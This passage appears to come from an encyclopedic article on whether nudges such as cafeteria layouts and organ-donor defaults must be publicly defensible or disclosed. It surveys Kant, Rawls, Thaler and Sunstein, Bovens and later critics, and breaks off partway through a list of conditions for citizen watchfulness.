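# The publicity condition for nudges and experiments on disclosed nudges

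## Nudges, defaults and the demand for openness

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably steers people without removing any options or changing their cost much. Governments, employers and shops use nudges, often without saying so. The publicity condition is a proposed limit on this practice. In its mild version, a nudge is legitimate only if whoever uses it could defend it in public. In stricter versions, they must also tell the people being nudged. Philosophers disagree about which version is right, if any. Psychologists and economists have tested the effects of disclosure by telling people about a nudge and then recording what they choose.

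The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word "nudge" its present sense in their 2008 book *Nudge*. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's 2011 report on British policy, *Behaviour Change*, quotes their definition. A nudge alters behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", and avoiding it must take little effort or money. Putting fruit at eye level is therefore a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Thaler and Sunstein call the setting in which someone decides the *choice architecture*. The *choice architect* designs that setting, and the *chooser* is the person whose choice it steers.

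### A cafeteria and a donor form

*Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) describes two cases that come up constantly in the debate. In one, cafeteria staff want their customers to eat better, so they put the healthy food at eye level and the unhealthy food lower down. Customers then take more of the healthy food than they would have if the staff had laid everything out at random. The menu and prices are unchanged, and customers who want the unhealthy food can still reach down for it.

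In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagined the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what people take. She can pick the order that she thinks leaves customers best off, pick one at random, or pick the one that will make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein doubted that anyone would recommend the random order or the malicious one. They argued that the food has to go somewhere, and that wherever it goes will have some effect. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't mean that somebody has to choose the layout in order to steer people, since a random layout influences customers without anyone intending it to. Thaler and Sunstein also defended moving the desserts to a separate spot, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one, which goes beyond the influence that is unavoidable. Still, if some influence is always there,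 critics cannot sensibly ask for a cafeteria without any, but they can ask the staff to be open about what they are doing.

The other case is a driving licence application form that includes a question about joining the organ donation register. The licensing office adds the applicant's name unless the applicant ticks a box to stay off the register. Officials designed the form this way to get more donors, and more applicants join than would if they had to tick a box to get on. The form relies on a *default*, the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. The *default effect* is how much making an option the default increases the share of people who choose it.

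Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in figures that Thaler and Sunstein cite, found that initial enrolment in an American workplace savings plan rose from 49 to 86 per cent under automatic enrolment, where employees are in unless they opt out. Making everyone choose also raises enrolment compared with an opt-in rule, though by less than automatic enrolment does, so it is not neutral either. Many employees would rather not have to decide.

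The experimental record is more uneven for organ donation. FORRT's *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one repeat of a well-known 2003 experiment on donor defaults and counts it as a success. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), who ran that repeat, also ran a related experiment on consent to receive health information. They found no default effect in that experiment or in a version adapted to organ donation. People in the health-information experiment consented more often when the scenario used positive wording.

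That last result is a *framing* effect. Framing means presenting the same facts or options in different words or form, which can change what people choose. McPherson and Smith (2009) give the stock medical example in *Nudging for Equality Values in Libertarian Paternalism*: people are far less likely to undergo a procedure when told that 10 per cent of patients are dead after five years than when told that 90 per cent are alive, although each figure entails the other. Choice architects can change the wording of a donor form as well as its default. Kessler and Roth (2025) report that many attempts by policymakers to increase donation over the past two decades have focused on how to frame the registration question.

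The donor form influences whether people register, but more registrations need not mean more transplants. Presumed consent is a separate matter, a legal rule under which the state treats people as having no objection to donating after death unless they registered one or told someone close to them. England adopted such a rule in May 2020, and consent rates did not rise afterwards, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, which compares England with Spain. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (2026) puts opt-outs in England at about 3 per cent of potential donors with a known registration status, against 37 per cent who had registered as willing by 2025. The Dutch figures look better for the policy. Families agreed to donation in 60 per cent of cases in 2021 and 56 per cent in 2025, compared with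 48 per cent in the best year under the old opt-in system. But countries usually make other changes alongside an opt-out law, and *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* concludes that legislation alone makes little or no discernible long-term difference.

Thaler and Sunstein oppose presumed consent for organ donation, and in the preface to the 2021 edition of *Nudge* they complain that everyone took them for supporters of it. Presumed consent is also less open than a question on a driving licence form, which the applicant at least sees, because a presumed-consent law can apply to someone who has never been asked.

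Writers on nudging also disagree about what counts as a nudge. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee limited the term to influences that work without getting people to consciously weigh their options, which excluded media campaigns and plain information. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, use a wider definition. They count a sign warning swimmers about a dangerous river as a nudge, because enough people want to avoid drowning for the sign to influence behaviour. They distinguish nudges that inform, nudges that trigger a mental shortcut, and nudges that block one, such as a compulsory cooling-off period before a purchase. A warning sign's purpose is already obvious, so the debate over openness mostly concerns nudges that trigger shortcuts, such as defaults, framing and food placement.

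### Why critics ask for openness

Bans, taxes and information campaigns seldom raise the problem. Governments generally announce them, and people tend to know when one applies and how it is supposed to influence them (Michaelsen 2024, *Transparency and nudging*). But a diner gets no similar notice that the salad was put at eye level on purpose.

Michaelsen finds three complaints in the literature. The ethical complaint is that a nudge that works outside the chooser's awareness may be manipulative and so threaten their autonomy. The political complaint is that citizens of a democracy expect to be able to inspect what their government does and how. The third is a suspicion that nudges depend on people not knowing about them; in the philosopher Luc Bovens's phrase, they "work best in the dark".

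These complaints do not all call for the same remedy. A ministry that listed its nudges in a public register might satisfy the political critic without making the diner any better informed. Michaelsen proposes that when the worry is manipulation, choosers need to know at least that a nudge is present and what it is meant to get them to do.

### What there is to disclose

Anyone who demands openness has to say what should be open. De Marco and Douglas distinguish three kinds of facts that could be. *Environmental facts* describe the setting, such as the fact that registration is the default on the donor form. *Effect facts* describe how the setting affects people, such as the fact that this default makes an applicant more likely to register. *Nudger facts* describe the choice architect, who made registration the default because they knew it would bring in more donors.

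An applicant can learn the environmental fact from the form, because the text beside the box has to convey it, more or less, for anyone to know how to opt out. An ordinary form doesn't state the effect fact. To know it, the applicant must have learned some psychology elsewhere, or the officials must have added a line explaining that people tend to leave such boxes as they find them. The nudger fact is even harder to learn. An applicant who knows all about defaults may have no idea whether somebody chose this one deliberately or a clerk just copied an old template. De Marco and Douglas raise this difficulty themselves, and they also question how much of the population knows about nudging techniques.

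Whether the clerk's copied template counts as a nudge depends on the definition. Thaler and Sunstein's wording covers any *aspect* of the choice architecture that steers people, so it includes the template. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff prefer to define a nudge as an *intervention* with an aim behind it. On their account, an accidental default is not a nudge, and there is no nudger fact to disclose. An applicant looking at the form cannot tell whether the default was deliberate, which is a reason to want the choice architect to tell her, even if nobody planned it.

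Each kind of fact can be stated generally or about a particular nudge. A government could truthfully announce, without mentioning the driving licence form, that people often face choices with a default, that they are then more likely to end up with the default option, and that officials often set defaults with this in mind. On De Marco and Douglas's reading, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch ask for something close to this general announcement, while Bovens wants a watchful person to be able to recognise each instance. Openness about the general techniques is called *type transparency*, and openness about each nudge where it occurs is called *token transparency*.

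### Four kinds of transparency

People who agree on which facts matter can still disagree about what it takes to be transparent about them. De Marco and Douglas distinguish four standards:

- *Hypothetical disclosure*: the choice architect would be able and willing to reveal the nudge and defend it, whether or not that ever happens. Thaler and Sunstein took this standard from the political philosopher John Rawls.
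- *Actual disclosure*: the choice architect does tell people, either the public at large or the choosers themselves.
- *Hypothetical awareness*: the chooser, or at least a watchful chooser, can easily become aware of the relevant facts.
- *Actual awareness*: the chooser is aware of them.

Disclosure differs from awareness because the choice architect discloses a nudge, or would disclose it, while the chooser can become aware of it without the architect's help.

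In the cafeteria, the same layout can meet one of the four standards and fail another. Suppose the manager has a good health case for her layout and would happily explain it to anyone, but nobody asks and she puts up no sign. She meets the standard of hypothetical disclosure but not that of actual disclosure. Her willingness to explain doesn't help a diner who has never heard of placement effects and has no easy way to find out about this one.

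Suppose the cafeteria manager publishes the policy on the company's website. She has disclosed it to the public, but diners who never visit the page learn nothing from it. Whether she has done enough depends on whom the standard requires her to tell. A sign over the counter would reach more diners, though probably not all. In two studies of defaults that Michaelsen reviews, about a third of participants noticed unaided that the researchers had preselected an option. A message pointing this out raised the share only to almost 60 per cent. People who notice a disclosure may also not understand it. In several other experiments, about half of the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions testing their understanding.

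People can also be aware of a nudge that nobody has disclosed. De Marco and Douglas imagine someone who reads the opening of their paper and then visits a cafeteria where only the healthy dishes are in prominent places. That reader can easily recognise the nudge, although the staff have not mentioned it. Most diners have not read the paper, so which nudges pass the standard depends greatly on how watchful choosers are assumed to be. The House of Lords committee called the line between nudges that nobody could discern and nudges that people could discern but almost never will "imprecise".

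A customer can notice a nudge in the same way even if the manager wants to hide it. Suppose she puts the most expensive and least healthy snacks at eye level to increase revenue, which she could never defend to her customers, and one regular realizes what she is doing. The nudge is transparent to him in the sense of actual awareness, even though it fails both disclosure standards. The person behind him may notice nothing, so the same nudge can be transparent to one customer but not another.

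The rest of the dispute concerns what kind of openness, about which facts, makes a nudge legitimate, and whether a nudge still works once people have been given that openness. If officials tell applicants about the donor default and registrations don't change, one of the main arguments for keeping quiet fails. If registrations fall, somebody has to decide whether openness justifies losing those donors. Hausman and Welch, quoted by De Marco and Douglas, hold that governments should tell people about such efforts "even if doing so undercuts their effectiveness".

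## The view that a nudge must be defensible in public

Thaler and Sunstein took the standard of hypothetical disclosure from Rawls, but the idea is older. According to Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010), Rawls traced his own version through the philosopher Kurt Baier to Immanuel Kant. The versions differ in what must be public and who must know it, so a nudge can pass one and fail another.

### Kant's test

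Kant set out his test in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on politics and international law. He wrote that actions that bear on other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). A maxim is the policy on which someone acts. An official can apply the test without telling anyone her plan. She identifies the policy behind it, imagines that everyone knows that policy, and considers whether it could still be carried out.

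A policy can fail Kant's publicity test because announcing it would defeat it. Kant's example is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its own territory. If the large state announced the plan, the small states would unite or rival powers would compete for the neighbour, and the plan would fail. A policy can also fail the test because nobody could openly admit to it without provoking universal opposition. Kant held that only the injustice of a policy could explain opposition that we can foresee from everyone. The second idea is more convincing, but the cases Kant works through are all plans that publicity would defeat, and he never makes clear why such plans must be unjust.

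Kant called his publicity principle "only negative", meaning that it can expose an unjust policy but cannot certify a just one. His reason was that anyone with decisively superior power has no need to conceal his plans. A ruler whom nobody can resist loses nothing by announcing that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, whether or not the threat is just.

A nudge can also be unfair even when disclosing it does little harm to the business using it. A supermarket with no competitor within thirty miles could put up a sign explaining that it keeps the most expensive snacks at eye level because shoppers reach for them. It might lose hardly any sales, but the layout could still be unfair to the shoppers.

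Kant's test also allows some secrecy, because it applies only to the maxim, not to the particular action or the official's private motives. A civil servant who works hard on the donor form because she wants a promotion can keep that motive to herself.

Kant also wrote that policies that *need* publicity to succeed agree with both politics and right, a principle that commentators on nudging seldom mention. Warnings and reminders come close to this description because, as Sunstein (2018) points out in *Misconceptions about nudges*, they do not work if people cannot see them. But a default or a shelf position can work whether or not anyone advertises it, so only Kant's negative test is of use for the nudges that people argue about most.

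### What Rawls required people to know

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, used publicity for a different purpose. He imagined people choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. The principles would govern the *basic structure*, meaning the major social institutions taken together as one scheme. The choosers could consider only principles that met five formal conditions: they had to be general, apply to everyone, be public, rank conflicting claims and serve as the final court of appeal.

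Under the publicity condition, the people choosing principles must assume that everyone will know those principles as well as if they had all agreed to them. Rawls distinguished this from the condition that principles apply to everyone, because everyone in a society could understand and follow a principle without it being common knowledge that they did. Since the choosers must assume this common knowledge, they must also consider its effects, particularly whether it would help sustain social cooperation.

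Rawls described institutions in the same way. Everyone who takes part in one knows what its rules require of everybody. Each person also knows that the others know the rules, that they know he knows them, and so on. Rawls conceded that actual institutions do not always meet this condition, but called it a reasonable simplifying assumption. He also allowed groups within an institution to make rules for themselves that only their members know, as long as the rules serve generally accepted ends and do not adversely affect anyone else.

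Rawls said more about what publicity involves in *Political Liberalism*, a later book about how citizens with different religions and philosophies can share a conception of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the requirements from both books under the name "the doctrine of public rules". Under the first requirement, a principle fails if it works only while some citizens are unaware of it, or unaware that others know about it.

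People must also be able to follow the principle, so it must give clear directives, and citizens must be able to get the facts they need to apply it. Rawls used this requirement to argue against principles that distribute welfare, since nobody can measure welfare accurately across a whole society. He preferred principles that distribute what he called primary goods, such as rights and income, which people can observe.

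Finally, people must be able to check whether others are generally complying, though they need not be able to check on each individual. For example, we can tell from the state of the streets whether people on the whole refrain from littering, without knowing who dropped what.

Supporters of the doctrine give three arguments for it. The argument from *political autonomy* is that citizens have a strong interest in freely identifying with the constraints they live under, which they cannot do if they don't know about those constraints or cannot discern them. The argument from *civic friendship* is that pursuing justice together is a good that citizens miss if they cannot see one another's contributions, just as members of an orchestra would miss something if they could not hear each other play. The argument from *stability* is that people are more likely to support institutions they can see are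 just, so public principles should last longer.

The stability argument is purely instrumental and rests on a claim about psychology that could be false. The other two arguments depend on how much weight one gives to the interests they are based on. Critics of Rawls's closely related views on public justification have denied that political autonomy matters enough to justify restricting the use of otherwise sound reasons, and have argued that citizens can achieve civic friendship by other means.

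The philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked the doctrine more directly. Suppose a husband says that his bad back keeps him from doing the washing up. Nobody else can tell exactly how bad his back is, or add up all the chores he and his wife have done over the years. It would be odd to conclude that justice has no bearing on who does the housework. Cohen thought that people owe a good-faith effort in such cases, even when no public standard can settle whether they have made it. One reply is that clear, checkable standards matter most when a duty demands a lot compared with the good it does, because people who make large sacrifices have reason to want to know that they are not doing more than their share. Lippert-Rasmussen (2008), in *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice*, doubts that Rawls held a version of the constraint strict enough to rule out Cohen's position, or that Rawls's reasons for publicity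 would support one.

This dispute matters little for nudges. Cohen's housework example counts against the demands for clarity and checking, but not against the requirement that a principle not depend on ignorance. That requirement is the part of Rawls's account that a critic of hidden steering would most want to use.

### Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle

In the 2008 edition of *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein wrote that the publicity principle, "in its simplest form", bars a government from any policy "that it would not be able or willing to defend publicly" to its citizens. They gave two reasons for the principle. A government that adopts a policy it could not defend faces embarrassment, and perhaps much worse, if the policy and the reasons for it come out. More importantly, in their view, such a government fails to respect its citizens and treats them as tools. They compared this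 to lying, because a liar also uses other people as means.

The argument from embarrassment is only as strong as the chance of exposure. A ministry that was sure it could keep a nudge secret would have no embarrassment to fear. The argument from respect applies even if nobody finds out.

Thaler and Sunstein applied the principle to several cases. Employers who automatically enrol their staff in a savings plan do so openly, and can honestly say they think most workers will be better off. Thaler and Sunstein doubted that firms could say the same about forcing employees to hold the company's own shares. They also discussed an American advertisement that showed an egg frying in a pan while a voice said, "This is your brain on drugs." They granted that people might well call it manipulative, but held that it did not violate the principle. So on their account a nudge can pass the publicity test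 and still be manipulative, and anyone who objects to manipulation will need a further test. They objected to subliminal messages even if a government announced them in advance.

The 2021 edition keeps the core of the principle but extends it to every choice architect, in business as well as in government. In 2008 Thaler and Sunstein wrote that a government changing a legal default, for instance to encourage organ donation, should not be secretive about it. In 2021 they added that the government should disclose and explain the change, and preferably let the public comment beforehand. Their model was American regulators, who generally publish draft rules for comment before finalizing them, and have done so for fuel economy labels and graphic cigarette warnings.

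Sunstein had gone further in his own writing. In a 2015 passage that De Marco and Douglas quote, he wrote that nudges "should be visible, scrutinized, and monitored", with public scrutiny in advance as far as feasible. In 2018 he again asked for transparency, public debate and independent monitoring, including continuing evaluation of how nudges work in practice. He was answering people who distrust governments, and his reasons there had little to do with embarrassment or respect. He accepted that officials may lack information, give in to interest groups or share everyone else's biases.

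An official who sincerely believes in a bad default will have no trouble defending it to herself, which is a good reason to want actual scrutiny. If she has to publish a draft, somebody outside the office may tell her why she is wrong. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in 1861 when he argued for open voting. He said that publicity makes a person work out beforehand "what he shall say if called to account for his actions".

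Scrutiny also has drawbacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that expert advisers at central banks who were concerned about their careers were less likely to voice dissent when their discussions were public. Designers of a government form might also be less frank with each other if outsiders could read every exchange. A consultation on a finished draft would avoid much of that problem.

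But a consultation mostly reaches people who follow regulation, and an applicant at the licensing counter may never hear of it. Sunstein's standard for transparency does not solve this problem. He calls a cafeteria with the fruit in front "entirely transparent" because diners can see where the food is, but in the same paragraph he accepts that they may not know why it is there. In De Marco and Douglas's terms, such diners know the environmental fact but not the nudger fact.

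### What changed in the borrowing

Thaler and Sunstein present their principle as Rawls's, but they use it to test single policies, down to the wording of a sign, while Rawls tested principles for a society's basic institutions. Rawls did not expect his formal conditions to rule out much on their own. He noted that together they exclude the various forms of egoism but none of the traditional conceptions of justice. It would be surprising if one of those conditions, applied to cafeterias and tax letters, separated good nudges from bad ones.

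Rawls's condition also differs from Thaler and Sunstein's in what citizens must know. Rawls's imagined choosers must suppose that everyone in their society knows the principles and knows that the others know them. Thaler and Sunstein's official only has to be ready to defend the nudge. She could meet their condition in a country where no citizen had ever heard of nudging, but her policy would not be public in Rawls's sense. In this respect their principle is closer to Kant's test, which an official can also apply in private.

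Rawls's own account gives critics of nudging limited help. He separated the rules of an institution, which have to be public, from the *theory* of the institution, which covers how people are likely to behave under those rules. Designers may draw on that theory. Ideally, he wrote, they would set the rules so that people following their own interests also serve desirable social ends. On this division, the instruction to tick a box to stay off the donor register is a rule, so applicants must know it. The finding that people tend to leave such boxes alone is part of the theory, and Rawls's definition of a public institution does not obviously require the form to mention it.

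The word "defend" is also ambiguous, because people can defend a policy with many kinds of reasons. Rawls's separate doctrine of *public reason* requires those who use political power to justify it with reasons that all citizens could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. An official who defended the donor default by pointing to patients waiting for transplants would probably satisfy this doctrine, but one who said that scripture commands organ donation would not. Thaler and Sunstein's principle sounds more like this doctrine than like the publicity condition, but they do not specify which reasons count.

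It is also unclear what "able or willing" should mean. A shameless minister may be willing to defend anything, and a timid one may be unwilling to defend a good policy. For the principle to be useful, being able to defend a nudge has to mean having a good defence of it. The official still has to make the difficult judgement of what a good defence would be.

### The donor default under each version

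To apply Kant's test to the donor form, suppose the licensing office prints a line above the box saying that it registers people by default because this brings in more donors. The policy passes if applicants read the line and carry on as before, and fails if they resent the tactic and tick the box to opt out in large numbers. The official therefore needs to know how applicants would react, which she cannot work out by reasoning alone. Kant also wrote as if publicity either defeated a plan or had no effect on it, so his test does not clearly settle whether a default passes if it keeps, say, two thirds of its effect once people know about it.

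Rawls did not design his condition for forms, but we can still test the form against his requirements. The rule is on the page, and each applicant can assume that everyone else gets the same page. One tick is easy to understand, and the office can publish the number of registrations for anyone to inspect. The form may fail the requirement that success must not depend on ignorance. The policy can work in full view if applicants stay on the register because they take the default as advice, or because they were happy to donate and it saved them the effort of signing up. But if many of them stay on because they never noticed the box, the policy depends on their not knowing what they have agreed to.

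Thaler and Sunstein's version is the easiest to pass. The officials can say that transplants save lives and that anyone who objects need only tick a box. The form passes even if they never have to say this. Passing doesn't show that the form is the best one available. Sunstein recalls that he and Thaler argued in *Nudge* for asking people outright, when they get their licences, whether they want to be donors.

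The officials' speech also described the form in a flattering way. They could have said of the same form, just as truthfully, that the office expects some applicants to overlook the box and counts them as donors anyway. Few ministers would want to say that in public.

### The police raid and the level of description

Kant's test has the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a police operation against a local mafia. If the state announced that the police would raid on a particular day, the mafiosi would hide and the raid would fail. A policy that includes the date therefore fails the test, yet hardly anyone would call the raid unjust for that reason. If the policy is described more generally, as raiding suspected criminals without warning, the state can publish it without harm. Most people already assume that the police do this.

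The more specifically a plan is described, the more likely publicity is to defeat it. Officials would have to give up many innocent plans if they had to test each one in full detail, but almost any plan could pass if they chose the description themselves. The encyclopedia gives the example of a judiciary that really aims to keep the peace but lets people believe it aims at justice, because they then accept rulings more readily. It could not announce this without undermining itself, but it could announce the broader policy that institutions may sometimes pursue one legitimate goal under the name of another without defeating that policy. Even Henry Sidgwick's defence of secrecy in morals might pass if stated vaguely enough.

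The same nudge can also be truthfully described in different ways, and whether it passes the publicity test can depend on the description. "We design our forms to serve the public" would pass for any form, but "We put the opt-out on page three because few people read that far" would probably fail, even if both were true of the same form. Neither Kant nor Thaler and Sunstein give a rule for choosing between two true descriptions.

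Whether a policy passes the test also depends on which public one imagines. Kant seems to have had ideal, rational judges in mind, but his examples involve real states with armies and interests. With a real public, the result can depend on things that have nothing to do with justice. A large state could safely announce that it wanted its small neighbour's land if it knew that nobody would intervene. A donor default could fail because of a false rumour that doctors neglect registered donors. An ideal public would give more consistent answers, but somebody has to work out what its members would say, and an official who does this alone is likely to conclude that they would share her view.

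The best reply comes from the legal philosopher David Luban, who suggested in 1996 that when publicity would frustrate a policy, this counts against the policy only if people's reactions rest at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The mafiosi would hide to escape arrest, which gives them no complaint against the raid. The small states would unite to avoid conquest, which is an excellent reason. If people turned against a policy merely because the true account of it was complicated, their reaction would show little about whether the policy was just.

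Under Luban's proposal, applicants who opted out on the donor form because of a false rumour would not show that the form was unjust. Those who objected to being put on a register through inattention would have a better case, and an official would have to take their objection seriously even if they were few.

His proposal also suggests how much detail the description should include. The police have a good reason to leave the date of the raid out of their policy, since publishing it would help suspects evade a law that is itself public. A court can still examine the raid afterwards. The office has no similar reason to test its policy only under a vague description, because the law allows applicants to tick the box and stay off the register. The office should be able to defend the default to applicants as it actually works, including its effect on people who leave the box unticked.

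This reply requires knowing already which objections to a policy are justified, so publicity cannot serve as the quick, independent test of justice that Kant hoped for. The encyclopedia entry expresses doubt that the Kantian test can be rescued at all. Publicity still has a more modest use, because an official who has to write down a specific defence of a nudge may discover that she doesn't have one. Luban thought the best way to get officials to frame policies that could withstand publicity was to make it more likely that the policies would actually face it, which is an argument for disclosing nudges.

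## The view that people must be told, or be able to notice

Luban's argument concerns officials, who may design better policies when they expect scrutiny. Other writers ask what choosers must be able to find out. Bovens (2008) approached this question through a puzzle about television in *The Ethics of Nudge*.

### Carrots on television

Bovens imagines a government that wants to reduce obesity and learns that many people with poor diets watch a particular programme. It inserts pictures of happy carrot-eaters, too briefly for any viewer to notice, and Bovens assumes for the sake of argument that these subliminal images work. Thaler and Sunstein object to such messages, announced or not, because people cannot see them and so cannot monitor their use. Bovens asks what makes the cafeteria any better, since most diners don't notice why the salad comes first either.

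A government could announce its use of either technique, so a general announcement cannot distinguish them. Bovens, who drew the distinction between type and token transparency, therefore looked to particular instances. A diner can see at the time that somebody has put the food in a certain order, whereas a viewer needs special equipment to detect a particular image of a carrot.

If each instance of a nudge must be open, the cafeteria might seem to need a sign. Bovens drafted a billboard to go beside the food line, explaining that people tend to take the items they come to first, that many customers are trying to lose weight and find it hard, and that the staff have put the healthier snacks earlier to help them. He did not recommend putting it up, because he expected techniques that "work best in the dark" to achieve less the more openness we demand about each instance.

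Bovens drew on an old example about car radios. People buying a new car readily add an expensive radio, but they would not spend that much on the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, they try to be consistent, either by refusing the radio at the start or by letting themselves buy it the next day. Bovens took this to show that they had been acting on a pattern they could not endorse. Likewise, nobody thinks a food's position at the front of a line is a good reason to eat it, so a diner who learns that the order is influencing her may correct for it. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, points out that Bovens gave no direct evidence that openness has this effect. Experimenters have since tested the claim, as Michaelsen records.

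Bovens settled on a compromise in which the cafeteria needs no billboard as long as a watchful person could work out the intention behind the layout and "blow the whistle" if the government went too far. One reason was that a government with permission to use subliminal images would hold a "blank check", and might splice in advertisements for itself before the next election. The other was that even if a majority votes for a government that nudges, some citizens will not want it to interfere with their choices, and they should be able to unmask each attempt. Bovens therefore thought that any citizen should be able to choose to be watchful, not just a few watchdogs with sophisticated equipment.

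The compromise is weaker than it seems, because a watchful diner can notice that the salad comes first (the environmental fact) without learning why the manager put it there (the nudger fact). The manager may care about her health, make more money on salad or need to use up lettuce. His compromise also protects only people who are paying attention, while the nudge still works on everyone else. He accepted this because it keeps nudges effective.

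### Telling people at a cost

Hausman and Welch were less willing to protect the effectiveness of nudges. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, finds that people who feel uneasy about government nudges often struggle to say why, and he credits Hausman and Welch with identifying a common source of the unease. A nudge leaves people's options unchanged, so they remain free in a narrow sense, but it may still weaken their control over their own choosing. In a passage that Gingerich (2015) quotes, Hausman and Welch wrote that, to the extent that nudges are attempts to weaken this control, they are "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion".

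Hausman and Welch compared a driver who wears her seat belt to avoid a legal penalty with a person who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver resents the law, but she has weighed the penalty and decided. The person brushing his teeth has not decided in the same way. Thaler and Sunstein had pointed out that some influence is always present. Hausman and Welch replied that an accidental layout may affect diners just as strongly as a planned one, but only the planned one "imposes the will of one agent on another".

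For these reasons they demanded actual disclosure, even if it made nudges less effective. They called it "one important way" to prevent abuse and respect autonomy, which leaves room for other safeguards. Those are needed because they seem to ask only for general information, which a ministry could provide while still using subliminal messages about carrots. Their demand is stricter than Bovens's because the government must actually disclose what it does, but it seems looser because general information would be enough.

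How much the lost effectiveness matters depends on why people stop complying. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, argue that if disclosure weakens a nudge, it is probably because people realise that the nudge leads away from their own goals, in which case the loss is a good thing. But some people might reject a pension default that suits them simply because they dislike being steered, and that loss would harm them. Schmidt would accept some loss of this kind to stop officials from imposing their will on others.

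### Different openness for different nudges

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argued that passing Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle does not make a nudge acceptable. An official who is ready to defend her policy if asked may still be an ordinary paternalist. They also noticed that Thaler and Sunstein's verdict on subliminal advertising relies on a stricter rule, that people must be able to see and monitor the influence.

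If the stricter rule applied to every nudge, it would forbid some that Thaler and Sunstein like. Their book praises stripes painted on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago, which make drivers approaching a dangerous curve feel that they are speeding up. Most drivers would not work out why they slowed down. A road engineer who knows that such details affect driving would also have to choose between ignoring them, which neglects people's safety, and using them, which breaks the rule.

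Hansen and Jespersen's solution was to set different requirements for different nudges. They call a nudge transparent if we can reasonably expect the people it steers to work out its purpose and how it works from the nudge itself. Pelle Guldborg Hansen (2017) later added that they must be able to infer who is behind it. Hansen and Jespersen also distinguish nudges that influence deliberate choices from those that influence what people do without thinking. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of nudge.

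| Kind of nudge | Examples | What Hansen and Jespersen ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent, influences a deliberate choice | A picture of a fly in a urinal; "look right" painted on London streets; a licence form that makes applicants answer the donor question | Little beyond the nudge's own visibility |
| Transparent, influences automatic behaviour | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane; illusions of speed bumps | Readiness to defend it publicly, and an easy way to complain |
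| Not transparent, influences automatic behaviour | A cafeteria rearranged so that people head for the salad first; a donor register switched from opt-in to opt-out | Active disclosure of aims and methods, and possibly general consent |
| Not transparent, influences a deliberate choice | Wording the risks of surgery to favour one treatment | Each person's explicit consent to the particular nudge |

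The illusory speed bumps were in Philadelphia, where planners put ten sets on a half-mile stretch of road. Average speed fell from 38 to 23 miles per hour within a month. A driver understands the illusion as soon as she has passed one, but by then she has already braked. Hansen and Jespersen therefore hold the planners responsible for the effects, which would include drivers learning to ignore real speed bumps. They think Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle is the right standard for cases like this one, though not for nudges in general.

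Hansen and Jespersen object most strongly to hidden influences on deliberate choices, because the person influenced still gets the blame. Society leaves the decision about surgery to the patient and holds her responsible for it. A doctor who words the risks so that she will agree has largely made a decision she must answer for. Announcing that doctors sometimes do this would not help, since people are responsible for particular decisions. Hansen and Jespersen would allow an exception for enforcing important laws that protect others from harm. Otherwise they want officials to look for even-handed wording, citing ballot papers, which can list the candidates in random order.

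Hansen and Jespersen also used the classification to reply to Bovens. They argued that openness does not always weaken a nudge, since the fly in the urinal and the sign on the London street work *because* people see them. This is right, but it does not answer Bovens's main example, the rearranged cafeteria, which Hansen and Jespersen themselves put among the nudges that people cannot see through. The two sides also disagree about Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees commit part of a future pay rise to their pensions. Hansen and Jespersen count it as transparent, whereas Bovens suspected that fewer people would join if someone explained the psychology to them. Both could be correct, because an employee can see that the scheme is meant to get her to save without knowing why she finds it easier to give up next year's money than this year's.

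Some nudges are hard to classify as transparent or hidden. Hansen and Jespersen call default double-sided printing transparent, because anyone who prints a page will notice it, and they call the donor default hidden. But one applicant may read the donor question and choose deliberately, with the default in plain view, while another skips the question. Hansen accepts that transparency varies with people's competence. He also holds that a transparent nudge cannot be manipulative, but this follows from his definition of manipulation as underhanded. Some critics whom Ivanković and Engelen cite think that people can manipulate each other openly and still do wrong.

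### How watchful is a watchful person?

Bovens never said how much effort or knowledge his watchful person needs. Schmidt says this person should be able to detect a nudge and grasp its purpose "with not unreasonable effort and understanding". Ivanković and Engelen define watchfulness in more detail, as people's capacity to detect nudges that work against their own aims, supported by resources they can turn to. A watchful person is neither oblivious to nudges nor constantly aware of them.

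They first consider requiring that an average person would notice the nudge without trying. Officials could then use only nudges that people recognise before being affected by them. This would rule out the rearranged cafeteria and fake potholes painted on a road, which drivers recognise as fake only after slowing down.

Another possibility is to train every citizen to spot nudges, which would let officials use more of them. But people who could stay alert to nudges all day would hardly need them. The training would also be laborious and might not succeed. The psychologists Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found that encouraging people to think carefully did not make them less susceptible to framing.

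A society could also rely on experts to watch for nudges and warn everyone else. Ivanković and Engelen want such experts but do not think they are enough. Citizens would depend entirely on the experts, and nothing would stop a government from introducing more nudges than anyone could keep track of.

They prefer what they call a democratic conception, in which people need the opportunity to be watchful but need not use it all the time. It has four conditions:

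- Citizens learn the basics of how biases and choice architecture affect behaviour.
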